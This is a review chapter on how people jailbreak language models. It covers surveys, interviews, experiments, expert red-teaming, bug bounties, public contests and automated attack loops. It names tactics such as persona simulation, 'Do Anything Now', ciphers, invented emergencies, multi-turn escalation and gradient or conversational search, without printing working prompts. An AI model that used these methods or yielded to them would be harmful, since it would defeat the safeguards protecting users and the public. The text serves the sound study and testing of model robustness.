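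Grosse and Ebert (2025) estimated this share for the UK in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. In June and July 2024, they screened 3,270 adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The group closely matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. They invited the roughly 36% who used a chatbot at least once a week to take a longer survey. Removing anyone who rushed or failed a quality check left 906 respondents.

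The survey did not use the word "jailbreak", because people may do it without knowing the term. The first question was whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused an answer or a task. Respondents who said yes were then asked whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot produce something it had at first refused. Of the 906 respondents, 114 had tried once and 117 several times, which together is 25.5% of the sample. The paper also gives 27% and 28%, because it calculates some percentages on a smaller base. If the people who dropped out behaved like the rest, this corresponds to about 9% of all UK adults, not counting attempts by people who use chatbots less than weekly.

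Only 351 people remembered a refusal, so about two-thirds of them had tried to get past one. This suggests that if a developer blocks more harmless requests, more people will look for ways around the blocks.

The figure depends on a broad definition. Grosse and Ebert count any attempt to overcome a chatbot's built-in limits, whether or not it worked. If the cooking assistant from the earlier example refuses to give a cheesecake recipe and the user replies that it's for a birthday, that reply counts. Some of the refusals may not have come from safeguards, since 47 people said they had noticed the refusal because the chatbot showed an error. One person said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. The researchers suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most cases better than "jailbreaking". A stricter definition would give a lower figure, but we can't tell how much lower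 because the survey collected no prompts.

Other features of the survey lower the figure. People who had never noticed a refusal skipped the second question, so that question missed anyone who always starts with a copied jailbreak and never sees a refusal. Some people may also have used a jailbreak but preferred not to admit it, even anonymously.

The result is consistent with the much lower rates in chat logs. In Zheng and colleagues' log, about 5% of conversations with GPT-4 contained a flagged attempt. The survey counts people who have ever tried, so someone who tried once in a year of daily use would count fully in the survey but add only one such conversation among hundreds to a log.

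People's three main reasons for trying were testing the chatbot's limits (14.2% of the whole sample), entertainment (13.4%) and getting information they wanted (13.2%). Each reason applied to slightly more than half of those who had tried, since 65 people chose two and 38 chose all three.

These answers partly reflect the choices the survey offered. Its first draft listed only two motives, and the volunteers who tested it suggested adding the testing of limits, which respondents then chose most often. None of the choices mentioned doing harm, so someone who wanted help with a fraud could truthfully have ticked "to obtain desired information". The survey is good evidence that play and curiosity are common motives, but it tells us almost nothing about how rare harmful motives are.

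Men were twice as likely as women to have tried jailbreaking (32% compared with 16%). People who rated themselves as skilled with chatbots were also more likely to have tried it, as were very new and very long-standing users compared with those in between. Age made no significant difference. When Grosse and Ebert put these characteristics into a single regression, which estimates how well each one predicts the behaviour while holding the others constant, none was a significant predictor. Several of the characteristics overlap, which makes their separate effects hard to detect. The gap between men and women is so large that it is unlikely to be an accident of sampling, but the survey doesn't explain it.

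### What enthusiasts say they are doing

For *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people to learn the thinking behind their jailbreaks. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. They began with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The group included machine learning researchers, an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. The interviewers approached twelve people who were not men, but only four agreed to take part.

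*Hacc-Man* (Valentim, Falk and Inie, 2024), which shares an author with the interview study, notes that the interviews mainly reflect people with a high level of technical fluency or knowledge of language models.

The interviewers asked people to share their screens and talk through an attack as they carried it out, and recorded nearly 27 hours of video. They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build an explanation from what people tell them, without fixing a hypothesis in advance. They attached 265 different labels to more than 2,000 passages, grouped the labels, and continued until further interviews added little. Inie and colleagues mostly avoid reporting how many people said what, because 28 people chosen in this way can't show how common anything is.

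Their catalogue groups 35 techniques into 12 strategies and five broad categories. Language strategies change the form of a request, for instance by putting it into code. Rhetorical strategies try to persuade or distract the model as one might a person. "Possible worlds" strategies describe a setting where different rules apply, and fictionalizing strategies use a genre, a story or a role. Stratagems exploit how the system works. The catalogue also includes "prompt injection", in the broad sense that covers attacks by the user.

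Some of the stratagems would not show up in a collection of prompts. A user can ask for another reply to the same message, start a new chat, or raise the setting that controls how random the replies are. A prompt that works on the twelfth try looks the same in a screenshot as one that works on the first. The interviewees also described escalating over several messages, which Jiang and colleagues' study could not capture because it covered only single-message chats.

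The interviewees' accounts sound more like improvised play than security testing. Most people outside professional teams spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. One described idly wondering what a model would do, then spending an hour or two on trial and error. Another said the group chats where people picked up and altered one another's ideas were "exactly like improv". A third, who had performed improvised comedy, regarded publishing an attack and answering the responses as part of the act. Inie and colleagues call this the "alchemist mindset", because people mix ingredients without knowing why some combinations work.

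In this kind of play, the goal can change. One interviewee tried to get a fight scene between two fictional characters, but the model wrote a story in which they discussed their feelings and hugged. He found this hilarious and preferred it to the fight. It would count as a failure in a test with a fixed goal. Attackers who follow whatever looks interesting can come across behaviour that no test designer had listed, but there is no sensible way to calculate their success rate. Their work is also hard to repeat because most kept no organised record of their prompts or the model's replies, although many thought they should.

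Curiosity and fun were strong motives in the interviews too, but interviewees also gave motives that the survey's choices left out. Some worried about what would happen if nobody exposed the models' weaknesses. One wanted to show that safeguards fail quickly against a clever opponent. Others wanted a job in the field, or wanted attention, like the person whose post of a chatbot's parody reached about 100,000 people.

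All the interviewees said they meant no harm. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people would be unlikely to tell an interviewer about a crime. The researchers also studied people who shared their attacks openly, so they were unlikely to meet anyone with a reason to hide them.

The researchers describe the study as a snapshot and say that many of the techniques no longer work on the most popular models. One interviewee expected this and predicted that attacks relying on real ambiguity about what is appropriate would outlast those that order a model to ignore its instructions.

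### What people write when asked for a jailbreak

An experiment can include people who would never post a jailbreak online, and it records their failed attempts as well as their successes. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *Don't Listen To Me* after studying existing jailbreaks. They collected 448 prompts from forums, code repositories and prompt-sharing sites and sorted them into five categories, with ten narrower patterns. Nearly half (218) asked the model to simulate a different or less restricted AI system. Only ten relied on disguising the purpose of the request, for example as research or a joke.

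The researchers combined these prompts with harmful requests, sent them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, and had people score the replies. A refusal scored 0, a reply with no useful information 1, a general answer 2 and a detailed answer 3. Let s(q, i) be the score of the i-th reply to request q, with N replies to each of |Q| requests. They calculated two measures for each prompt:

expected maximum harmfulness = (1 / |Q|) × Σ over q of [the highest s(q, i)]

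jailbreak success rate = (number of replies with s(q, i) > 0) / (N × |Q|)

Suppose a tester makes two requests and collects five replies to each. The first request gets four refusals and one detailed answer. The second gets five replies that neither refuse nor help. The expected maximum harmfulness is (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 out of 3, and the success rate is 6/10 = 60%, even though only one of the ten replies would help an attacker. Yu and colleagues chose this lenient definition of success because they regard any failure to refuse as a breach of the model's rules.

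Even with this definition, average success rates for the five categories of prompt ranged only from 20% to 29%. The subject of the request mattered more. Requests for misinformation succeeded 31% to 40% of the time, depending on the category of prompt, and requests for explicit content 4% to 16%. Longer prompts succeeded slightly more often, but the correlation between length and success rate was only 0.21, so length accounts for about 4% of the variation. These rates describe three models that developers have since replaced.

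For the experiment, the researchers recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth. Nearly two-thirds were aged 18 to 25, and all had used ChatGPT. The researchers classed the half who had rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or lower on a scale of 1 to 10 as novices, and the half who had rated it at 6 or higher as "experts". Few of the experts had rated themselves above 7, so they were closer to keen amateurs than to the specialists developers hire. The researchers asked everyone to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. Participants saw no example jailbreaks, could make as many attempts as they liked, and stopped whenever they wanted.

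Most of the novices (39 of 46) began by asking directly for the story, as did 11 of the 46 experts. The model refused every time. Nearly half the novices then made a small change, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, but this also failed. Most of the experts (41) imitated jailbreaks they already knew. Experts obtained detailed stories more often and were more likely to find several ways that worked. Some novices got only refusals, but others succeeded without training or examples to copy.

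The novices' prompts were also more varied than the experts', possibly because the novices knew fewer jailbreaks to imitate. Several presented the request as a way of protecting someone from harm, a pattern that Yu and colleagues had not found among their 448 prompts. Everyone who tried this approach got at least one detailed story.

The pattern was missing from the collection, but Inie and colleagues had already interviewed jailbreakers who invented emergencies in which someone would be hurt unless the model helped. The collection was a poor guide to such tactics because it contained only ten prompts with a disguised purpose. People may rarely post these prompts because they are easy to make up on the spot and don't look like clever tricks. If so, experiments with novices can reveal tactics that people use in conversation with models but that rarely appear in public collections.

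Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. Access made no statistically significant difference to each person's best result (p = 0.12), but with 46 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The task probably made participants look more capable than other requests would have. Misinformation was the easiest subject in the researchers' tests of existing prompts, and a model needs no specialist knowledge to write a fake news story. Valentim and colleagues also point out that setting a single challenge may have affected which strategies people chose. Their own project, an arcade game, offers six challenges, such as persuading a car dealer's chatbot to give away a car. Players can choose among these goals but can't invent one, and the game accepts only winning answers its designers entered in advance. An experiment like this can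 show how people attempt a jailbreak, but not whether they would have wanted the forbidden output.

### Turning failed attempts into a tool

One participant had a model write a prompt, passed it to the target model, and returned the reply to the first model so that it could improve the next attempt. Yu and colleagues built a tool that automates a similar loop, with a second model as the judge. The tool rewrites failed prompts using three kinds of change that had helped in earlier tests.

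They ran the tool on 766 prompts that had failed in the experiment, with a limit of 100 rounds for each. It turned 729 of them (95%) into prompts that produced fake news. The other 37 were short, simple requests from early in people's attempts.

The result is less dramatic than it looks because small chances add up over 100 rounds, as they do for someone who tries 100 copied prompts. An independent 3% chance per round would be enough to reach 95%. Resubmitting the original prompts 100 times unchanged would show how much the rewriting contributed. The tool also had only one goal and one target model, so the 729 successes all produced the same kind of story in different ways and give little evidence of how many separate weaknesses the model had. They do show that a novice's failed attempt can be a useful starting point for software that can keep trying.

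### Students attacking an Italian model

*Guarding the Guardrails* used a wider range of tasks. Its participants were 48 master's students from a course on AI and robotics at Sapienza University in Rome, each of whom had a two-hour session. They attacked Minerva-7B, a small model that a team at the university had trained on Italian and English text. Most of the attacks were in Italian, a language with few public examples of jailbreaks. But the study had no matching set of English attacks, so it can't show whether Italian made the model easier to jailbreak.

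In nine tasks, the students tried to make the model give harmful information, make biased statements, state falsehoods, reveal a secret word or break an arbitrary rule in its instructions. They produced 1,364 conversations, about 28 each, with an average of three attacking messages per conversation. Of the conversations, 185 (13.6%) succeeded.

The researchers labelled every conversation with the techniques it contained. Their taxonomy has seven families, each divided into techniques and variants, and lists the corresponding categories from earlier taxonomies. For example, it links its "benign context framing" to Yu and colleagues' "disguised intent". Researchers can use these links to check whether two studies found different tactics or only used different names for the same ones.

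The table gives the results by family. Many conversations combined techniques from several families, so they appear in more than one row.

| Family of techniques | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading context built up during the chat | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Overload and distraction | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
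| Conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Claims of special privilege | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and disguise | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| Ready-made triggers from automated searches | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

Conversations that used a technique succeeded about 14% of the time, roughly twice the rate for plain requests. The ranking of technique families is less certain. The success rate on the arbitrary-rule task was 48%, far above the overall average, so a family could rank high just because students happened to use it there. About half of all successes came from tasks involving the model's instructions, including the secret word, which provide little evidence of how easily someone could obtain dangerous information.

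The family at the top of the table includes attacks that move towards the forbidden request over several messages. A participant in the earlier experiment had suggested this approach, but when Yu and colleagues briefly tried it, their own target model began refusing halfway through. The students' results are a reason not to dismiss a tactic after one quick trial on one model.

Old prompts can also still work on models whose developers have not specifically defended against them. "Do Anything Now" succeeded in 7 of the 22 conversations where students used it, long after OpenAI had made many early jailbreaks ineffective on GPT-3.5.

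The researchers also tested whether the taxonomy could help a model detect jailbreaks. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful attacks, excluding those on the model's instructions, and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It recognised 65.9% of them without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. But the test included no harmless conversations, so a detector that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. It's therefore unclear whether the taxonomy made GPT-5 better at recognising attacks or just more likely to call any conversation a jailbreak.

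## Expert testers, bug bounties and public competitions

The students in Rome each had two hours to attack a small university model. A developer testing how well its strongest model resists attack needs people with more skill and time and, ideally, access before release.

In an early large exercise of this kind, Anthropic paid crowdworkers, who do short jobs online, to attack its models. Ganguli and colleagues published almost 39,000 of the attempts with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Paid workers are not necessarily experts, however. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, prompts from workers Anthropic had recruited combined far fewer tactics than prompts from chat logs.

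### How an expert exercise runs

OpenAI has brought in outside testers for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company organises this work. Its own staff begin the process because they have seen the early test results and know where the model has improved. They write down what might go wrong, who might cause it and whom it would hurt, then choose testers to suit those risks. The priorities included natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and misleading pictures and bias for DALL-E 3.

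Testers need to understand the subject as well as know how to attack a model. Someone who talks a model into giving laboratory instructions may not know whether they would work. Scientists therefore helped assess how well OpenAI's o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments.

The company also decides which version of the model to hand over, and this limits what the testers can discover.

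| Version | What testers can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | What the model could do for an attacker if every safeguard failed | How safe the finished product will be |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model's trained refusals hold | Weaknesses in safeguards that the developer has yet to add |
| Before release, with safeguards in and around the model | Whether the refusals and classifiers hold together | The effect of monitoring and account bans |
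| After release | How everything a customer encounters works together | The chance to fix a problem before users meet it |

Testers may also underestimate what the finished model will be able to do, because early versions are often harder to use. A jailbreak that works in the first week of testing may be of no use to the developer by the last week, because the model has changed.

Testers' instructions range from an invitation to explore to a list of subjects with a set way of reporting on each. OpenAI gives open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks and stricter ones when it already knows what it wants to check. What testers can do also depends on how they access the model. An API lets them send many prompts automatically, the ordinary product shows them what a customer would see, and a special platform displays several replies to a prompt side by side.

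Testers usually record each prompt and reply, the kind of problem, how serious they think it is and why. The explanation is useful because someone else decides what to do about the problem, and may not know enough chemistry or regional politics to see what is wrong with the reply.

### From a finding to a fix or a test

The developer then checks whether each reply breaks one of its rules. Sometimes no rule applies, and the developer has to write one or reconsider how the model should behave. Testers who talked to GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, found that it occasionally imitated the user's voice when it answered. This wasn't a jailbreak, because nobody had tried to get past a safeguard. OpenAI built a safeguard that restricts the model to its preset voices, and a test that detects when it uses any other voice.

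In the DALL-E exercises, testers got past the defences against sexually explicit images with prompts that describe something innocent that looks like something forbidden. Ahmad and colleagues call these prompts visual synonyms. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release.

Both examples show an advantage of expert testing over chat logs, since it can take place before any logs exist. Logs from older products are also little help with a new kind of product, such as one that talks. Developers can also give a limited number of customers early access. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports both targeted red-teaming in cybersecurity and biology and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. The partners were using the model for real work, so they could show how it behaved in ordinary use, but they had no particular reason to attack it.

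Expert time is expensive, and Ahmad and colleagues recommend turning findings into automated tests that the developer can rerun cheaply. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI started with prompts that testers had written about misleading images, sexual content and self-harm, then used GPT-4 to write many more like them. DALL-E 3 receives its requests through a language model, so a classifier checked whether that model refused each forbidden prompt or rewrote it enough to make it acceptable.

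A test built in this way mostly covers attacks similar to those testers have already found. A developer that stops hiring experts because its automated tests look good may only be checking that old problems have not returned.

The exercises also produce information that the developer can't safely publish. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known jailbreak can help people misuse the model. They add that testers who see a model early may gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business. Developers respond by restricting access and controlling what testers disclose. This makes the work hard for outsiders to repeat, so readers of a system card have to trust the developer's account of what the testers tried.

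### What experts find that users rarely do

The clearest evidence of how experts' attacks differ from users' comes from a set of jailbreaks that Anthropic researchers gathered for another purpose. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how much worse a model's answers become when a jailbreak is used. They chose 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty, from specialists at the UK and US governments' AI institutes, and from the research literature. Most came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards.

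Of the 28, 19 used ciphers to disguise both the text going into the model and the text coming out. The students in Rome used encoding or disguise in only about 10% of their conversations, and many of the public prompts that Yu and colleagues collected relied on pretence.

Skill explains part of the difference, but the target probably explains more. An expert attacking a recent Claude model has to get past classifiers as well as the model, and disguising the request can help with that. Ciphers are useless against a model that can't decode them, which may be why they did poorly on the small model in Rome. Zhu and colleagues also chose the 28 for variety, not at random, and many came from people trying to defeat safeguards against biological weapons in particular.

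Experts still use the tactics that ordinary users like, such as role-play. It appeared among the other nine jailbreaks in the collection and was one of the most successful strategies in a public contest that Anthropic held in 2025.

### Two attempts to break the same kind of safeguard

That contest followed a bug bounty on the same kind of safeguard, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes both. The safeguard consists of classifiers trained on examples that a language model generated from written rules about what to allow. For the bug bounty, Anthropic invited independent testers to attack a prototype protecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to produce detailed answers to all ten.

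Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task, an average of about 16 hours each. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the standard was strict, and a technique that unlocked nine of the questions would not have met it. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so part of its strength came from blocking requests that a usable product would have to allow.

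Anthropic then reduced the refusals and opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025. Participants had to pass eight questions about chemical weapons in order. The 339 people who took part spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. Another came close, but had to feed the model parts of one answer and make substantial changes for some of the other questions.

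The company paid the four winners $55,000 in total, or about $15 per hour of all participants' time. A contest is therefore a cheap way for a developer to buy attempts, largely because the other 335 participants were unpaid. The company offered no prize until the third day. The successes came after that, but participants had also had more time to learn, so the timing doesn't show how much the prize money helped.

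The bounty found no universal jailbreak and the demonstration found one, which may look like evidence that the revised system was weaker. A rough calculation suggests otherwise. If people find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in t hours is

P(none) = e^(−rt).

If the bounty's testers had succeeded at the demonstration's rate of one success in 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in their 3,000 hours would have been e^(−3000/3700), or about 44%. Two equally strong systems could therefore easily produce these results. The calculation assumes that all hours are equally productive, which they are not, but it shows that the difference between zero successes and one is weak evidence that one system is stronger.

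The demonstration differed from a real attack in ways that helped the participants. They learned almost at once from a grading program whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses as they appeared. But a real attacker may have much longer than a week.

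The grading program also made mistakes. It was an instance of Claude that compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and it sometimes refused to grade the material. This happened with about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. Most participants resubmitted their answers. Anthropic later estimated that running the grader again would have changed 0.26% of all results.

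### Later bounties

Anthropic has continued to pay for jailbreaks. Its next programme, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raised the top reward to $25,000, and it later ran a bounty on Claude Fable 5. It also keeps a standing programme on HackerOne, a website through which companies receive and pay for reports of security flaws. This programme is meant partly to give people a single legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already circulating, and partly to check whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the testers.

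For the second generation of its classifiers, which it announced in 2026, Anthropic reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. (The same announcement says that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak, which seems to refer to the public demonstration.)

Anthropic expresses the result as 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, the lowest rate of any system it had tested. That is one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. The rate falls when testers send more unsuccessful messages, so it depends on how they work as well as on how strong the system is. The absence of a universal jailbreak is also weak evidence of improvement, because at the rate from the 2025 demonstration, 1,700 hours of testing would produce none about 63% of the time. Anthropic's direct comparison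 of designs is better evidence, since it found that letting the classifier read the request and the answer together cut testers' successful attempts by more than half.

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported that an automated attack could get past the deployed classifiers almost every time. If the testers in a bounty find nothing, that shows only that those people failed in the hours they spent, and someone with a different method may still succeed.

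### How long it takes an expert

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts only if the forbidden answers it gets are about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The fortyfold rise between two systems, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours, was for requests about biological misuse, one of the subjects that developers defend most heavily. Davies's timings in *State of Jailbreaks* show that defences are uneven. One model took his team about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects, so its developer could truthfully advertise the five hours even though other requests took far less time. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. AISI also found harmful requests that some models answered without any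 jailbreak.

Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric", and one reason to agree is that chance has a large effect on how long a search takes. If a system takes seven hours to break on average and the chance of success is the same in every hour, about 13% of searches would end within the first hour. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a fortyfold gap, but it could easily explain the difference between five hours and seven.

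Davies says that his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. If the team was more skilled when it attacked the later system, seven hours understates how much harder that system was to break. The figures also cover only AISI's experts, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. It notes that a model that complies may still give answers that are wrong or that a novice couldn't use.

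Seven hours of AISI's time can't be compared with 3,000 hours of work in a bug bounty, because the institute's specialists have spent years attacking the strongest models and begin each search with techniques that worked before. Many entrants to an open contest have much less experience and fewer proven techniques. The systems tested and the definitions of success also differed.

More recent results suggest that experts still need only hours to find jailbreaks. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. According to OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-5.6, as reported by the security vendor Penligent, AISI found universal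 jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, and AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Developers therefore need to do more than block the attacks experts report, because the same tactic may work in another form.

Expert knowledge can also make automated attacks more effective. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release from the research non-profit FAR.AI, reports that 385 of 500 attacks composed with experts' help were universal jailbreaks for the model Grok 4.5, compared with 63 of 1,000 random combinations of the same published techniques.

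### Public competitions

Open competitions attract many more testers, but they are less skilled on average than hired experts. One of the first large competitions took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. About 2,200 people attacked eight language models from different developers in 50-minute sessions. They chose from 21 challenges on subjects ranging from cybersecurity to misinformation, and earned points for success. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped organise the event, counted more than 17,000 conversations.

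Someone has to judge what the participants submit, which is a large job at this scale. If each of 17,000 conversations took two minutes to read, reading them all once would take about 570 hours, and a second opinion on each would double that. Many of the decisions are also harder than checking for a secret word. To confirm that a model has stated a falsehood about a law, for example, the judge has to know the law or look it up.

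The 2024 event was smaller, with 495 participants, but required more of each one. *To Err is AI* (McGregor and colleagues, 2024) describes this open-ended bug bounty, in which people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. To win money, participants had to show that the model's public documentation needed to change because it didn't make clear the model's purpose, capabilities or hazards. They therefore had to make a case for a more general weakness, since a single shocking reply might only show that the model sometimes fails, which may already be documented.

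This brings the reports closer to what a developer can use, but it makes judging slower. A panel from OLMo's safety programme had to decide whether each report supported its claim and whether the documentation already covered the problem, and reasonable judges can disagree about both. The 2023 design produced many small results that were each quick to judge, while the 2024 design called for fewer, larger claims that experts had to assess.

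The largest of these competitions tested agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf, for instance by sending emails or making purchases. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran it with AISI in 2025. Participants tried to make the agents break their rules in 44 realistic situations, and every model failed at least some of the time. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports 1.8 million attempts on 22 anonymous models, which produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. These appear to be the competition's totals, although the article attributes them to AISI's testing in general.

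Only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but each model received about 82,000 attempts on average and so failed about 2,800 times.

The figures cover more than jailbreaks, because participants attacked the agent directly in some situations, as a dishonest user would, and used prompt injection in others. A company worried about its own customers needs the results for direct attacks separately from those for prompt injection, which matter more to a company worried about outsiders.

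Reading 1.8 million attempts at one minute each would take 30,000 hours, so a contest of this size depends on software for most of its judging. Entrants soon learn what the software accepts, and some may then find attempts that pass but would be of no use to a real attacker.

AISI used attacks from the competition to test whether more capable models resist attack better. It compared each model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how often a selection of the attacks succeeded against that model. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI and Davies conclude that safeguards improve mainly when companies invest in them. Reusing attacks gives every model the same test, but a fixed selection can't adapt to each model's weaknesses as a human attacker would.

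### What testers say about their work

Competitions and government institutes choose their own targets, or at least announce them openly, but much expert testing takes place inside companies, where the tester's employer also wants to release the product. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did this work or were close to it. They used the first two interviews to improve their questions and the other 15 for the formal study. The participants included company staff, contractors and university researchers, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year. The participants' work also included checking for harmful content in general, so not all of it involved jailbreaks.

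Eleven said that testing began only after developers had built the software, and four said that it sometimes began just before release. A serious flaw found that late is expensive to fix, and the people responsible for the schedule have a reason not to want it found. One contractor recalled that by the fifth day of a test, his boss was hinting that the team should let the defenders win. Another got into the system behind a weather forecasting product, including its sensors. Managers first thought the team's invented disaster reports might be good publicity, then angrily ordered the attacks to stop.

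These are individual accounts from people, some of whom referred others to the researchers, so they can't show how common such pressure is. But they illustrate how an exercise can end with few reported problems for reasons unrelated to the model.

An assigned goal can narrow the search just as much. One tester at a social media company worked from a list of banned keywords. A specialist who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. A model could pass such a test and still produce harmful text that contains none of the listed keywords.

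Familiarity with the system can have a similar effect. One interviewee said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model use that knowledge to decide where to look for flaws, and become less creative. A manager told another team to use its imagination, because engineers would already have fixed anything documented online. That assumption was risky, since AISI's 10-minute jailbreak and some of the Rome students' successes relied on publicly known techniques.

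Few of the interviewees used research on real users to decide what to test. Some tried to imagine a user's point of view, but when Ren and colleagues asked whom they were protecting, their answers were vague and varied widely. One company, however, placed particularly aggressive users in its red team. Without contact with users, experts can miss approaches that occur easily to other people, such as the protective pretexts that novices invented in the study by Yu and colleagues.

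The work can also be distressing. Testers who label violent or pornographic output described the work as exhausting, and most companies gave them no formal psychological support. At one company, managers gradually moved the work on pornography from men to women after some of the men complained or left. Ahmad and colleagues recognise the risk of psychological harm and recommend fair pay, informed consent and access to mental health care. Tired testers are also more likely to overlook subtle problems.

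Automation might relieve some of this burden, and 11 of the 15 interviewees had high hopes for it. But all 11 avoided relying on their existing tools, which they called inaccurate, weak or unsuited to their needs. One said that recognising harmful content often takes human thought. Some used AI for narrower jobs. A contractor who needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test a system had ChatGPT rewrite a few good examples into many variants, and the rest of his team adopted the method. A university researcher thought that better tools would still need experts in each field to supply the first examples and principles, because software has nothing to build on in a new subject.

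## Automated search for jailbreaks

Researchers can use an automated attack to measure how well models resist jailbreaks. They choose a list of forbidden requests, a query budget and a judge, run the same software against several models, and count how many requests each model fulfils. The usefulness of the count depends on which attacks the software can find, and therefore on how it searches.

### The attack loop

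Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes prompts, scores them by the target model's responses, selects the most promising, and updates its method to improve the next proposals. The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

Suppose the target is the cooking assistant that must not give dessert recipes. The software writes ten requests for a cheesecake recipe. Nine get refusals and score 0. The tenth gets a reply that lists cream cheese and biscuits but no quantities, and scores 3 out of 10. The software keeps that prompt, writes ten variations of it and tests those. Partial scores are useful because if every attempt scored 0, there would be no basis for choosing which prompt to vary.

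The update step distinguishes this search from running through a fixed list of prompts. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences against prompt injection. A standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but their own search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Altogether they attacked 12 published defences and got past most of them with success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. They used a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence at all, not how much computing power it would take.

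### Four families of method

Attackers with white-box access can calculate how any change to the input would affect the output. Other attackers see only the text the model produces, though some services also show the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens.

Gradient methods usually need white-box access. A gradient shows which small changes to the input would make the model more likely to produce a chosen output, such as a reply that begins by agreeing to help. The software uses the gradient to propose replacement tokens, tests a batch of them, keeps the best and recalculates. But gradients describe smooth changes, while the software has to swap whole tokens, and a small change in wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues therefore call current gradient attacks unreliable, though theirs succeeded 96% of the time against one jailbreak defence. The attacks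 are also slow. Nasr and colleagues report that GCG, the best-known example, makes 256,000 queries to find one 20-token suffix.

Evolutionary search keeps a collection of prompts, alters or combines them, and discards the ones that score badly. Tree search generates several revisions of each prompt and drops the weaker ones. A language model often does the rewriting in both methods, so the resulting prompts are readable and tend to resemble the ones the search started from.

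In reinforcement learning, the researcher trains the attacking model itself. Each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. Training takes many queries, but the trained attacker can then write new prompts quickly without searching again.

A conversational attacker is a language model that reads the target's replies and decides what to send next. Its weights stay the same, and it adapts by using the growing record of what it has tried. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) point out in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* that in PAIR, an early method of this kind, the attacker has access to its earlier attempts but the target sees each revised prompt without that history. The attacker therefore cannot build up to a request over several messages. Later methods carry on a multi-turn conversation with the target.

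| Family | Access needed | Feedback | Typical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Weights of the target, or of a similar open model | How likely a chosen output is | A string of apparently unrelated tokens |
| Evolutionary and tree search | Text replies | A score for each prompt | A readable rewording of an earlier prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | Text replies, in large numbers | A reward for each attempt | Fluent prompts that often resemble one another |
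| Conversational | Text replies | The replies, often with a score | A persuasive exchange, often long |

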